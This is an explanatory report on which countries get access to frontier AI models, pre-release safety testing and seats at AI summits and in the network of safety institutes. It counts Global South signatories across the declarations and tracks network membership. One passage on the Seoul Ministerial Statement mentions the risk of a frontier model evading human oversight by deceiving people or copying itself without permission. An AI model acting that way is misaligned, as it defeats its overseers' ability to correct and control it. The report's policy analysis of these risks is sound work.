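# Which countries get access to frontier AI models, safety testing and seats in AI governance

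## What is being shared out among countries, and who decides?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. A few companies build such models, nearly all of them in the United States and China, and other countries largely depend on what those companies and their home governments allow. The reasons are mostly money and hardware. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. It calls the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else "dependent states", though it notes that dependence varies.

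A dependent state can hope to use a frontier model, to test one before the developer releases it, and to have a seat where governments and companies discuss rules and testing methods. A country can easily have one of these and lack another, though talk of "access" or "inclusion" tends not to distinguish them.

British users lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models in the summer of 2026. In June the US Commerce Department had told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain licences before providing the two models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Yet on 23 July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot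 had launched Kimi K3 a week earlier, so this was not strictly pre-release testing. For comparison, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, the testers also ran leading American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, and ordinary customers do not get that access.

### Models, institutes and tests

Any definition of "frontier" has to be relative, because the most advanced models keep improving. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). A model that met this definition in 2023 would not meet it now.

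China is hard to classify. In autumn 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores on one composite index of 65 for the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, and 47 for the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It estimated that China was three to six months behind, with the gap perhaps growing to nine. China is therefore close enough to count as "at or near" the frontier, though a stricter cutoff could leave only one producer state. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and, with enough computing power, run them.

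An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI. Not all of these bodies have that name. Singapore gave the job to its existing Digital Trust Centre and the European Union to its AI Office, while the British institute has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. Araujo and colleagues treat the British, American and Japanese institutes as the original model, which is technical, governmental, focused on the safety of advanced systems, and without regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, also regulates the European market. Budgets differ a great deal too. Araujo and colleagues list about £100 million until 2030 for the British institute and $10 million for the American one in 2024/25.

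Pre-release testing is the evaluation of a model by an outside body before the developer releases it. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, describe the usual methods:

- automated tests of what the model can do;
- red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- "human uplift" studies, which measure how much more a person can do with the model's help;
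- tests of models acting with some autonomy, as agents.

The Kimi K3 exercise is an example of what testing can produce. On a benchmark of 41 recent vulnerabilities in a browser engine, Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code, while the most capable closed models reached it on about twenty. A government that gets such results before a model is released has some time to prepare its own networks.

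Testing a model does not let an institute without regulatory powers stop its release, and the British institute does not certify any system as safe. Kore and Dhawan also cite a warning from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably. If so, test results for one version may not hold for the next.

### Who decides

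The developer of a model used to decide who could use it. Anthropic chose the partners who could use its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model.

After the June 2026 order, according to *US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted American organisations, and OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews.com republished in July, made the stronger claim that the administration was now choosing which companies and entities could have the newest models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, also described power shifting from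 the laboratories to the government.

The June order is a legal act with visible effects, but the broader claim in the CNBC report rests on two unnamed people. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. The unnamed sources and the official could both be right if the government relies on requests that companies find hard to refuse. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) reports that Beijing is also tightening its control.

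Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is a privilege which the producing state can withdraw in days, even from allies. One episode involving one company's models shows that withdrawal can happen, but it is weak support for a general rule. Open-weight models are the main exception. Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and the limit on a country's use is its hardware. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs a lot of hardware to run.

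Developers mostly decide who can test their models before release. An institute with no power to demand a model has to ask for one, and the British arrangement began that way. Kore and Dhawan recount how Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, obtained promises of pre-release access from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Iyer points out in *From Safety to Innovation* that this creates a difficulty, because institutes need good relations with the companies whose products they are supposed to judge impartially. A country with a small market and no AI industry has less to offer in such a relationship. It can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but only after the weights are released.

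The host of a summit decides who gets a seat, and a club decides whom to admit. Just before the Bletchley summit, Global Partners Digital (2023), a British digital-rights organisation, objected that the organisers had invited only a handful of civil society groups. Its complaint was about campaigners and researchers, but the organisers had the same power over which states to invite.

An invitation is also useful only to a government that has someone to send. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the G7, the United Nations, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the International Organization for Standardization among the bodies already running AI initiatives. All of them draw on the same small pool of officials who know the subject.

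The value of a seat at a summit depends on what happens afterwards. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, countries and companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024 agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including a common view of when a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without mitigation. A seat there gave them a say in a real decision. They were due to confirm the thresholds in Paris in February 2025, but Kore and Dhawan write that safety had shrunk to a side event by then.

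### Five degrees of representation

"Represented" can mean almost anything from a name badge to a testing laboratory. Five degrees keep the meanings apart:

- **Absent**: the country has no delegation at the meeting and no place in the group.
- **Present**: it sends a delegation but does not put its name to the outcome.
- **Signatory**: it puts its name to a declaration or statement.
- **Member**: it has a standing place in a body that keeps working between summits.
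- **Able to test**: it has a public body with the staff to evaluate a frontier model, and an arrangement for getting hold of one before release.

The number of countries drops most after "signatory". *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) reports that over twenty countries at Seoul affirmed the role of safety institutes. Five months later, Araujo and colleagues found only seven jurisdictions with anything resembling one: the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Even that figure overstates the top category, because having an institute does not guarantee that a developer will hand over a model.

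A country can also be a member without being able to test. Kenya is not among the seven, yet it belongs to the international network of safety institutes (the Network, from here on). At the lower end, the distinction between being present and being a signatory can disappear, as it did at Bletchley, where every jurisdiction that took part signed the declaration.

A country's degree on the scale applies only to a particular forum or document, so the same country may be a member in one and absent from another. The scale also doesn't measure whether people in a country can use the models. British customers lost access to two American models in June 2026 without any change in their government's standing at summits or in the Network.

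### Two yardsticks for the Global South

Much of the argument about representation is about the "Global South", which has no agreed list of countries. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, prefer "Global Majority", meaning countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and where communities "have been racialized into ethnic minority groupings". Many people would recognise the history this describes, but the definition is hard to use for counting countries because two careful readers could apply it and produce different lists.

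Two cruder measures at least make it possible to count countries. One is membership of the Group of 77, which describes itself as the largest intergovernmental organisation of developing countries in the United Nations and has 134 members despite its name. The other is being classed as low or middle income by the World Bank, which sorts economies every July by gross national income (GNI) per head in the previous calendar year. In the edition that applied when governments signed the Seoul documents, high income began at $13,846 per head, according to Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups*.

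The yardsticks agree about most countries, including India, Kenya and Brazil. They disagree about seven that matter here.

| Country | In the Group of 77? | Income group, May 2024 | Income group, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | High | High |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | High | High |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | High | High |
| Chile | Yes | High | High |
| Mexico | No, with some doubt | Upper-middle | Upper-middle |
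| Türkiye | No | Upper-middle | Upper-middle |
| Ukraine | No | Lower-middle | Upper-middle |

The 2024 income groups come from *World Bank Group country classifications by income level for FY24*, a full copy of the Bank's list on the website of OTHM, a British awarding body. A separate copy of the World Bank (2024) list gives the same groups for Mexico and Türkiye. The 2026 groups come from *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), from ACPE, an American pharmacy accreditor. Ukraine has moved up a group since Seoul, but none of the seven has moved into or out of the high-income group.

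Group of 77 membership is harder to date. The *List of Negotiating Groups* from the UNFCCC, the UN climate body, includes the first four countries in the table and none of the last three, but it is undated and records membership as used in the climate talks. Mexico is the doubtful entry. According to a March 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Group of 77*, Mexico left after it joined the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, in 1994. It may have rejoined since, and if it had done so by May 2024, it would count as Global South on both measures and the number of disagreements would fall to six.

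The results depend on how the Global South is defined. Of the seven jurisdictions with a safety institute in October 2024, only Singapore belongs to the Global South by Group of 77 membership, and none does by income. Neither measure is better for every purpose, because Group of 77 membership reflects how governments align themselves when they negotiate, while income better indicates whether a country could pay for a testing body.

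China counts as Global South under both definitions, since it appears on the UN climate body's list of the "Group of 77 and China" and the World Bank classes it as upper-middle income. But it is also one of the two producer states, so a total that includes it can make the countries with no frontier developer look better placed than they are. It therefore makes sense to give the figure with and without China.

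### Timeline

- **November 2023**: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the British and American governments announce their safety institutes.
- **May 2024**: The AI Seoul Summit takes place, and over twenty countries affirm the role of safety institutes.
- **November 2024**: The Network holds its inaugural meeting in San Francisco.
- **February 2025**: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris. The United Kingdom renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
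- **December 2025**: The Network becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The summit series moves on to New Delhi two months later.
- **June 2026**: The US government issues its licensing order to Anthropic on 12 June, and later in the month allows a release to selected American organisations.
- **July 2026**: The White House launches a clearinghouse with the private sector for cyber vulnerabilities, and UK AISI and CAISI publish their test of Kimi K3.
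- **October 2026**: Anthropic describes stronger defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

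## Which countries signed the Seoul documents?

Governments at the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 produced three texts, which people often refer to collectively as "the Seoul Declaration". Ten countries and the European Union signed the Declaration itself, along with an annex on the science of AI safety. The next day, 27 countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The number of Global South countries depends on the text, with at most one among the ten and at least nine among the 27.

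### What the signatories agreed to

The Declaration mostly describes the leaders' shared outlook. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", said they wanted their countries' AI rules to be compatible, and supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes. They also said they would "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions of AI governance. They did not name any specific danger from frontier models. The full wording of all three texts is in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

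The annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, has the same parties and is more practical. It lists steps they might take together:

- sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks;
- exchanging evaluations and data sets, or building them jointly;
- monitoring harms and safety incidents;
- setting up shared technical resources.

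The list begins with "may", and "as appropriate" qualifies several items. The annex's last paragraph, which led to the Network, states the leaders' shared ambition to develop an international network "among key partners", a phrase they did not define.

The Ministerial Statement covers danger in the most detail. Ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing or using chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The plan for shared risk thresholds comes from this statement, and ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, this was the first time countries had agreed to develop such thresholds together.

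None of the three texts is legally binding. They have no provisions for ratification, inspection or penalties, and they use "affirm", "recognise" and "plan to" where a treaty would use "shall". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted that the Ministerial Statement lacked specifics.

Some of the ministers' commitments also meant little for most of the countries that made them. Ministers recognised a role in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions", but countries such as Chile and Rwanda had no frontier developers. They planned to share testing data through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", but most of the countries had no safety institute. A country with neither a frontier developer nor an institute mainly gained a say in drafting the thresholds.

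### Counting the signatories

The table sorts the 27 countries by the two criteria for the Global South: membership of the Group of 77 and low or middle income. It leaves out the EU, which is not a country. The income groups come from the World Bank list in force in May 2024.

| Counts as Global South by | Signed the Ministerial Statement | Number | Also signed the Declaration and annex |
|---|---|---|---|
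| Both yardsticks | India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda | 6 | None |
| Group of 77 only | Chile, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | 4 | Singapore |
| Income only | Mexico (Group of 77 status doubtful), Türkiye, Ukraine | 3 | None |
| Neither | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States | 14 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |

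Of the 10 countries that signed the Declaration, 1 qualifies by Group of 77 membership and none by income. Of the 27 that signed the Ministerial Statement, 10 qualify by membership and 9 by income, including 6 that qualify by both. Excluding China doesn't change these counts, because it signed neither text.

Counting Mexico as a Group of 77 member would raise the 10 to 11. In September 2023, eight months before Seoul, the group approved Mexico's "full reincorporation" by acclamation at its Havana summit, according to The Yucatan Times' *Mexico rejoins G77+China multilateral forum* (2023). But China Daily reported that the Mexican foreign ministry said it would first work out which topics and forums mattered to it and then "present its request to participate" in the group's work. The Yucatan Times gave the group's membership as 134 at the time, and the Group of 77 still gives 134 in 2026.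 Ten is the more cautious figure, but 11 is reasonable for anyone who treats the Havana vote as enough.

The count by income is firmer. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that six countries, including the Philippines, moved up an income group in the latest edition, but none entered the high-income group. Nine of the Ministerial Statement's 27 signatory countries would therefore still count as outside the high-income group today.

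The two definitions give similar totals, but the countries they cover are quite different. Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates make up nearly a third of the Group of 77 count, and all three can afford a testing body. Only six signatories, or seven with Mexico, meet both definitions. None of those signed the annex on safety science, which contained the plans for technical cooperation.

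### How the hosts chose participants

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the summit and published very little about how they chose the guests. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* (2024) described the expected attendees as "international governments and select global industry, academia and civil society leaders", but gave no criteria for choosing either group.

CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes a virtual leaders' session on the first day and an in-person meeting of digital ministers on the second. The hosts reused the Bletchley invitation list and, as at Bletchley, invited China only to the ministers' meeting. In Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders' text is headed "by participants attending the leaders' session". The ten signatories were therefore a group the hosts had assembled in advance,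 and a country outside it had not necessarily declined to sign.

Eight of the 27 signatories of the ministers' document are missing from the participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024): Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. That list has 20 governments, including China. The Asia Business Daily counted 21 delegations at the ministers' session, including the EU and the United Nations, so the British list is not obviously incomplete. The eight may have taken part remotely or agreed to the text by correspondence.

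Eight governments signed without appearing on the participants list, which slightly complicates the scale of representation, since "signatory" should rank above "present". The Global South's place in Seoul also looks weaker when these eight are left out. Of the 19 signatories on the participants list, six belong to the Group of 77 and five are low or middle income.

In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report from the youth advocacy network Encode, Podar, Baffour and colleagues offer three possible reasons why Global South countries stay away from these summits. Organisers may not have invited them, they may lack the officials and resources to contribute, or the agenda may not reflect their concerns. The report does not test which reason applies to which countries. A missing invitation does not explain most of the eight absences, since six of those countries had signed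 at Bletchley and the hosts reused that list. Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the absence of Israel or the Netherlands. CSIS called Seoul a "mini summit" with lower attendance than Bletchley, and some governments may not have thought it worth attending. The great majority of countries were on neither list, and the lack of an invitation is enough to explain their absence.

### What China did in Seoul

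China sent a delegation but did not sign. The UK government's press release of 22 May records that representatives from China's government, academia, civil society and leading companies joined that day's discussions on AI safety in person, but its list of signatories does not include China. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions but not among those that adopted the statement. The law firm Freshfields also told its clients that China was not among the 27 countries that signed.

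The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) wrote that Chinese representatives and companies signed "ministerial and business statements" in Seoul. This conflicts with the official lists, which are better evidence. The foundation may have merged the government text with the separate commitments that 16 companies made at the summit.

China signed neither the Declaration nor the Ministerial Statement. It could not have signed the Declaration, because the hosts had not invited it to the leaders' session, but it was present for the Ministerial Statement and probably could have chosen to sign it. The British release does not explain why China didn't sign, and expresses only a hope for "continued engagement with China".

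### Bletchley to New Delhi

The Seoul summit was the second of four so far. Its Ministerial Statement had almost the same signatories as the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. Brazil, China and Ireland signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, and Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories in Seoul.

The number of signatories jumped later, in Paris in February 2025, when about 60 countries and organisations backed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

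A year later both countries signed the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported the American signature. Published totals for New Delhi vary. Fortune gave 88 countries and international organisations, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gave 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), a copy of the text from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, names 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. It already includes Bangladesh, so adding Costa Rica and Guatemala makes 89 countries.

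| Summit and text | Endorsers | Group of 77 members | Low or middle income | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 12 (11 without China) | 10 (9 without China) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 10, or 11 with Mexico | 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
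| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60, including organisations | Not counted | Not counted | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and IFAD | About 40 | 39 (38 without China) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The New Delhi income count uses the 2025–26 groups in IASAS's *World Bank Group country classifications by income level*. That edition leaves Ethiopia unclassified. Ethiopia is clearly a poor country, and counting it as one would bring the count to 40.

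In New Delhi, 39 low- and middle-income countries signed, up from 9 in Seoul. But 49 rich countries, many of them European, also signed, up from 18, so the low- and middle-income share of signatories rose only from 33 to 44 per cent. The share of signatories belonging to the Group of 77 was about 43 per cent at Bletchley and not much higher in New Delhi.

Even more countries attended in New Delhi. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reported that about 118 took part, so perhaps thirty came without endorsing the text. China did roughly the reverse of what it had done in Seoul. It endorsed the outcome, although according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, one participant found that "Chinese participation was almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year.

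### Did more signatures mean less about safety?

The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not occur in the New Delhi text. The ministers in Seoul had discussed weapons and loss of human oversight, but the New Delhi signatories noted that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The text does not mention thresholds, outside evaluation or safety institutes, and although it is short, it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It requires little of its signatories, which helps explain why the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine all endorsed it.

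The two Seoul texts suggest the opposite, though. The 27 ministers were far more specific about danger than the ten leaders had been the day before, even though their group was nearly three times as large and more politically mixed. Bletchley doesn't fit the pattern either. Its 28 countries included China, and CSIS describes its declaration as calling on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing.

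The hosts' agendas explain the summits' shift away from safety better than the number of signatories does. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity to a series that had been about safety, and CSIS saw "some merit" in the complaint that this diluted the focus. French officials had already told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics in Paris, long before anyone knew which countries would sign there. India built its summit around access, skills and economic growth. From Paris onwards, each host also invited more countries than the last, so participation widened as the safety content shrank, and four summits are too few to separate the two properly.

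There may still be a trade-off between making a text specific and getting every large AI power to sign it. China signed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts but not the one text in the series that promised work on thresholds. The United States and the United Kingdom signed that text but refused to sign the Paris one. A handful of documents can't establish that one of these powers will always refuse a specific text, and nobody has published China's reasons for not signing.

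Poorer countries did not get firm promises of access, which might have made up for the reduced safety content. The New Delhi signatories recognised the importance of "the affordability of and access to AI resources", but they only took "note" of the voluntary, non-binding charter meant to deliver it. Less than four months after endorsing the New Delhi text, the US government issued the licensing order that cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's two strongest models. Fortune reported that many had hoped the summit would help middle powers shape the AI era, and that some who had hoped for a real shift left with mixed feelings.

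Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced it in New Delhi, where he urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers do not control AI governance. He also spoke of a focus on international law. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets out a broader plan, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the twin priorities of prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help shape the summit, and governments can join consultations beforehand. Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. It will be the second host from the Group of 77, after India.

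## How did the network of AI safety institutes get its ten members?

The Network grew out of the annex on safety science that ten countries and the EU signed in Seoul. Over the next six months Germany and Italy dropped off the planned membership list and Kenya joined it, which left nine countries and the EU. The list has not changed since. The members have never published a rule for who can join, so outsiders can only guess at the reasons for some of these choices.

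### From eleven signatories to ten members

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to CSIS, Germany and Italy were potential members at that point because they had signed the annex. In September Raimondo and Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, confirmed that Kenya would instead be the final member "at this stage". The ten held their first meeting in San Francisco that November.

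| Government | Signed the Seoul annex | Safety institute in late 2024 | Seat in the Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, EU, France, Japan, Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Planned | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | Undecided | Yes |
| Kenya | No | Undecided | Yes |
| Germany, Italy | Yes | No | Only through the EU |

The column on institutes combines Araujo and colleagues' count of seven with CSIS's account of the other members. France is a borderline case. In May 2024, two French research bodies announced a joint programme for evaluating AI, but CSIS noted that the government had not yet named it the country's official safety institute.

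*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) observed that Germany and Italy were taking part only through the EU. EU membership alone doesn't explain why they lack separate seats, because France is also a member and has one. France had the evaluation programme and was about to host the next summit. Either could have made the difference, but that is a guess.

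Kenya is the odder case because it had signed the Ministerial Statement in Seoul but not the annex, which CSIS calls the Network's founding document. Without Kenya, the Network would have had no African member and no low- or middle-income country. The US government may have wanted to avoid that, though neither CSIS nor Adan and colleagues give a reason for including Kenya.

### Does Kenya have a safety institute?

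Kenya had no institute when it joined, and it does not appear to have one now. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, CSIS wrote that neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would set one up. The established institutes were small, typically with 20 to 30 staff.

The Network's mission statement described its members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), so a government without a safety institute could take part through another office. Kenya sent Philip Thigo, its special envoy for technology, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

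The government published its *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) four months later. The strategy made only a weak commitment to a safety institute. Kenya would "potentially develop a national AI risk and safety institute", according to *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, an analysis by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

Kenya has been building other institutions in the meantime:

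- A bill published in 2026 would create an independent Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The bill would also put extra duties on high-risk systems, so the office looks more like a regulator than a testing laboratory.
- On 30 June 2026 the Cabinet set up a standing committee to steer the national strategy and coordinate policy, as CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes.
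- The Communications Authority has a regulatory sandbox, in which it supervises new AI applications.

Liz Orembo sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she calls the sandbox and membership of the Network Kenya's "encouraging first steps", and says that they still require the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems. She does not mention a national institute, and she probably would have if Kenya had one.

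Two other descriptions seem to suggest that Kenya does have an institute. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Network as bringing together "Institutes" in all ten places, including Kenya. Centre for Communication Governance's *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, a report from National Law University Delhi, includes Kenya in its survey of "existing and upcoming" institutes. "Upcoming" fits the Kenyan evidence better than "existing", and the British phrase is probably loose wording.

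Kenya has moved faster on diplomacy than on testing. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported on 17 September that the government was working on an AI safety declaration with countries including Australia and the United Kingdom. Five days later, Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic that covers safety and evaluation. Whitehead's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026) reported no funding or timeline for it.

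### Admission and inclusion

The annex had not defined its "key partners", and the mission statement set no criteria for membership. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, called the ten "initial members", which suggested that others might join. It named the US institute as the first chair and left the members to discuss in San Francisco the network's governance, structure and meeting frequency.

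Adan and colleagues found no formal procedure for determining eligibility or making decisions in the Network, which they considered "a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity". The Network had no secretariat, so the British and American institutes did most of the organising. According to CSIS, members by default decided by consensus or opted in to projects.

Both think tanks wrote before the first meeting, and the members may have agreed on rules in private since. The Network's main public statements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 list the members without explaining how another country could join. A country that wants to join therefore has no published standard to meet and no obvious way to challenge a refusal.

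The members promised in their mission statement to make inclusion one of their four priorities, alongside research, testing and guidance. They planned to share information and technical tools, "where appropriate", with rich and poor countries in every region. They also hoped to help a more diverse range of people and organisations take part in the science of AI safety.

The members could keep this promise to share with outsiders without admitting any of them to the network. Little money came with it. The launch included more than $11 million for research into AI-generated images, audio and text. The part most clearly aimed at poorer countries was $3.8 million that the United States set aside for that fiscal year, through its aid agency USAID, to support safe and responsible AI in partner countries.

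The US hosts invited scientists from governments outside the Network to the San Francisco meeting, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. But an invitation doesn't give a government any say in what the members decide afterwards.

### The new name and the new coordinator

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and dropped the words "safety" and "institutes" from the Network's name. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and evaluation. The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* refers to the UK's role as coordinator "in 2026", so the post may last a year, but the members have not published its terms.

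The British announcement discussed public trust, adoption and growth. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published two months later, was more open about national interests. It says CAISI takes part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests".

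This has some precedent in 2024. Before the Network's first meeting, CSIS had argued that the United States should aspire to lead it, partly because the resulting safety practices would mostly affect American companies. Governments usually join technical bodies to protect their interests, but the US government now states that purpose in its official description of the Network, next to wording that makes it hard to imagine CAISI supporting China's admission.

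The December announcement did not repeat the promise on inclusion. In February 2026, the members published eight points they had agreed on. One was that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently from place to place. That could improve tests for people outside the member countries, but it doesn't give their governments a part in running them.

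However, non-members can use the Network's first guidance on best practice, which it had completed by its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full capabilities. The French institute wrote a companion piece on what to prioritise when money, computing power and expertise are short. It recommends that evaluators first work out which decision a test will inform, then start with lightweight tests to see whether deeper ones are worth doing. Advice like this is probably more useful than another declaration to a government starting from nothing.

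UK AISI credited the Singaporean and Canadian institutes with two further companion pieces but mentioned none from Kenya. Kenya may still have contributed to the shared guidance, but the work UK AISI named came from members with established institutes.

### Ten members or eleven?

After the Seoul meeting, UK AISI listed the same ten members that the US government had listed in November 2024. The network appears to have added no members by early October 2026.

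The published counts still differ. A July 2026 paper gives the Network eleven members and counts both Kenya and Singapore as part of the Global South. The official lists all have ten members, which are nine countries and the EU. The extra member may come from counting the EU twice. NIST describes the Network as "ten countries" but includes the EU among them, so someone who took that phrase literally and added the EU would get eleven.

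How many of the nine belong to the Global South depends on how the term is defined. In February 2026 Thigo complained that the Global South had always been excluded from discussions of AI safety, and said of Kenya that "we're the only member" of the Network, according to the transcript accompanying Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026).

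He is right if countries are judged by income, since Kenya is the only member that the World Bank does not class as high-income. But two members, Kenya and Singapore, belong to the Group of 77. In 2024 the Kenyan broadcaster KBC made the narrower claim that Kenya was the first and only African member, which is true on any definition.

Thigo's broader complaint holds on each measure. Only one or two of the nine countries qualified, compared with about a third of those that signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Singapore's inclusion does little to answer his complaint, because the country is rich and had an institute from the start.

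### India, Brazil and China

None of these three had an established national institute when the founders drew up the list, but that can't fully explain their absence, because Kenya and Australia didn't have one either. None of the three had signed the Seoul annex, so they couldn't have joined the way Australia did, but Kenya hadn't signed it either. For India and Brazil, the best guess is that the US government started with a group it already had, added one member and stopped.

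**India** was already planning an institute. Iyer reported that the government had announced public consultations on one around the time of the Network's launch. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* argued that it could help connect richer and poorer countries and could be the first in the Global South, evidently not counting Singapore's.

The Indian institute seems to have been active by February 2026. At the New Delhi summit, Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, launched a separate Global South Network for Trustworthy AI and said that "the Indian AC" would sit on its steering committee. The automated transcript contains many errors, and "AC" is probably a mishearing of "AISI". The members of the older Network, which did not include India, had also arranged to meet at the summit.

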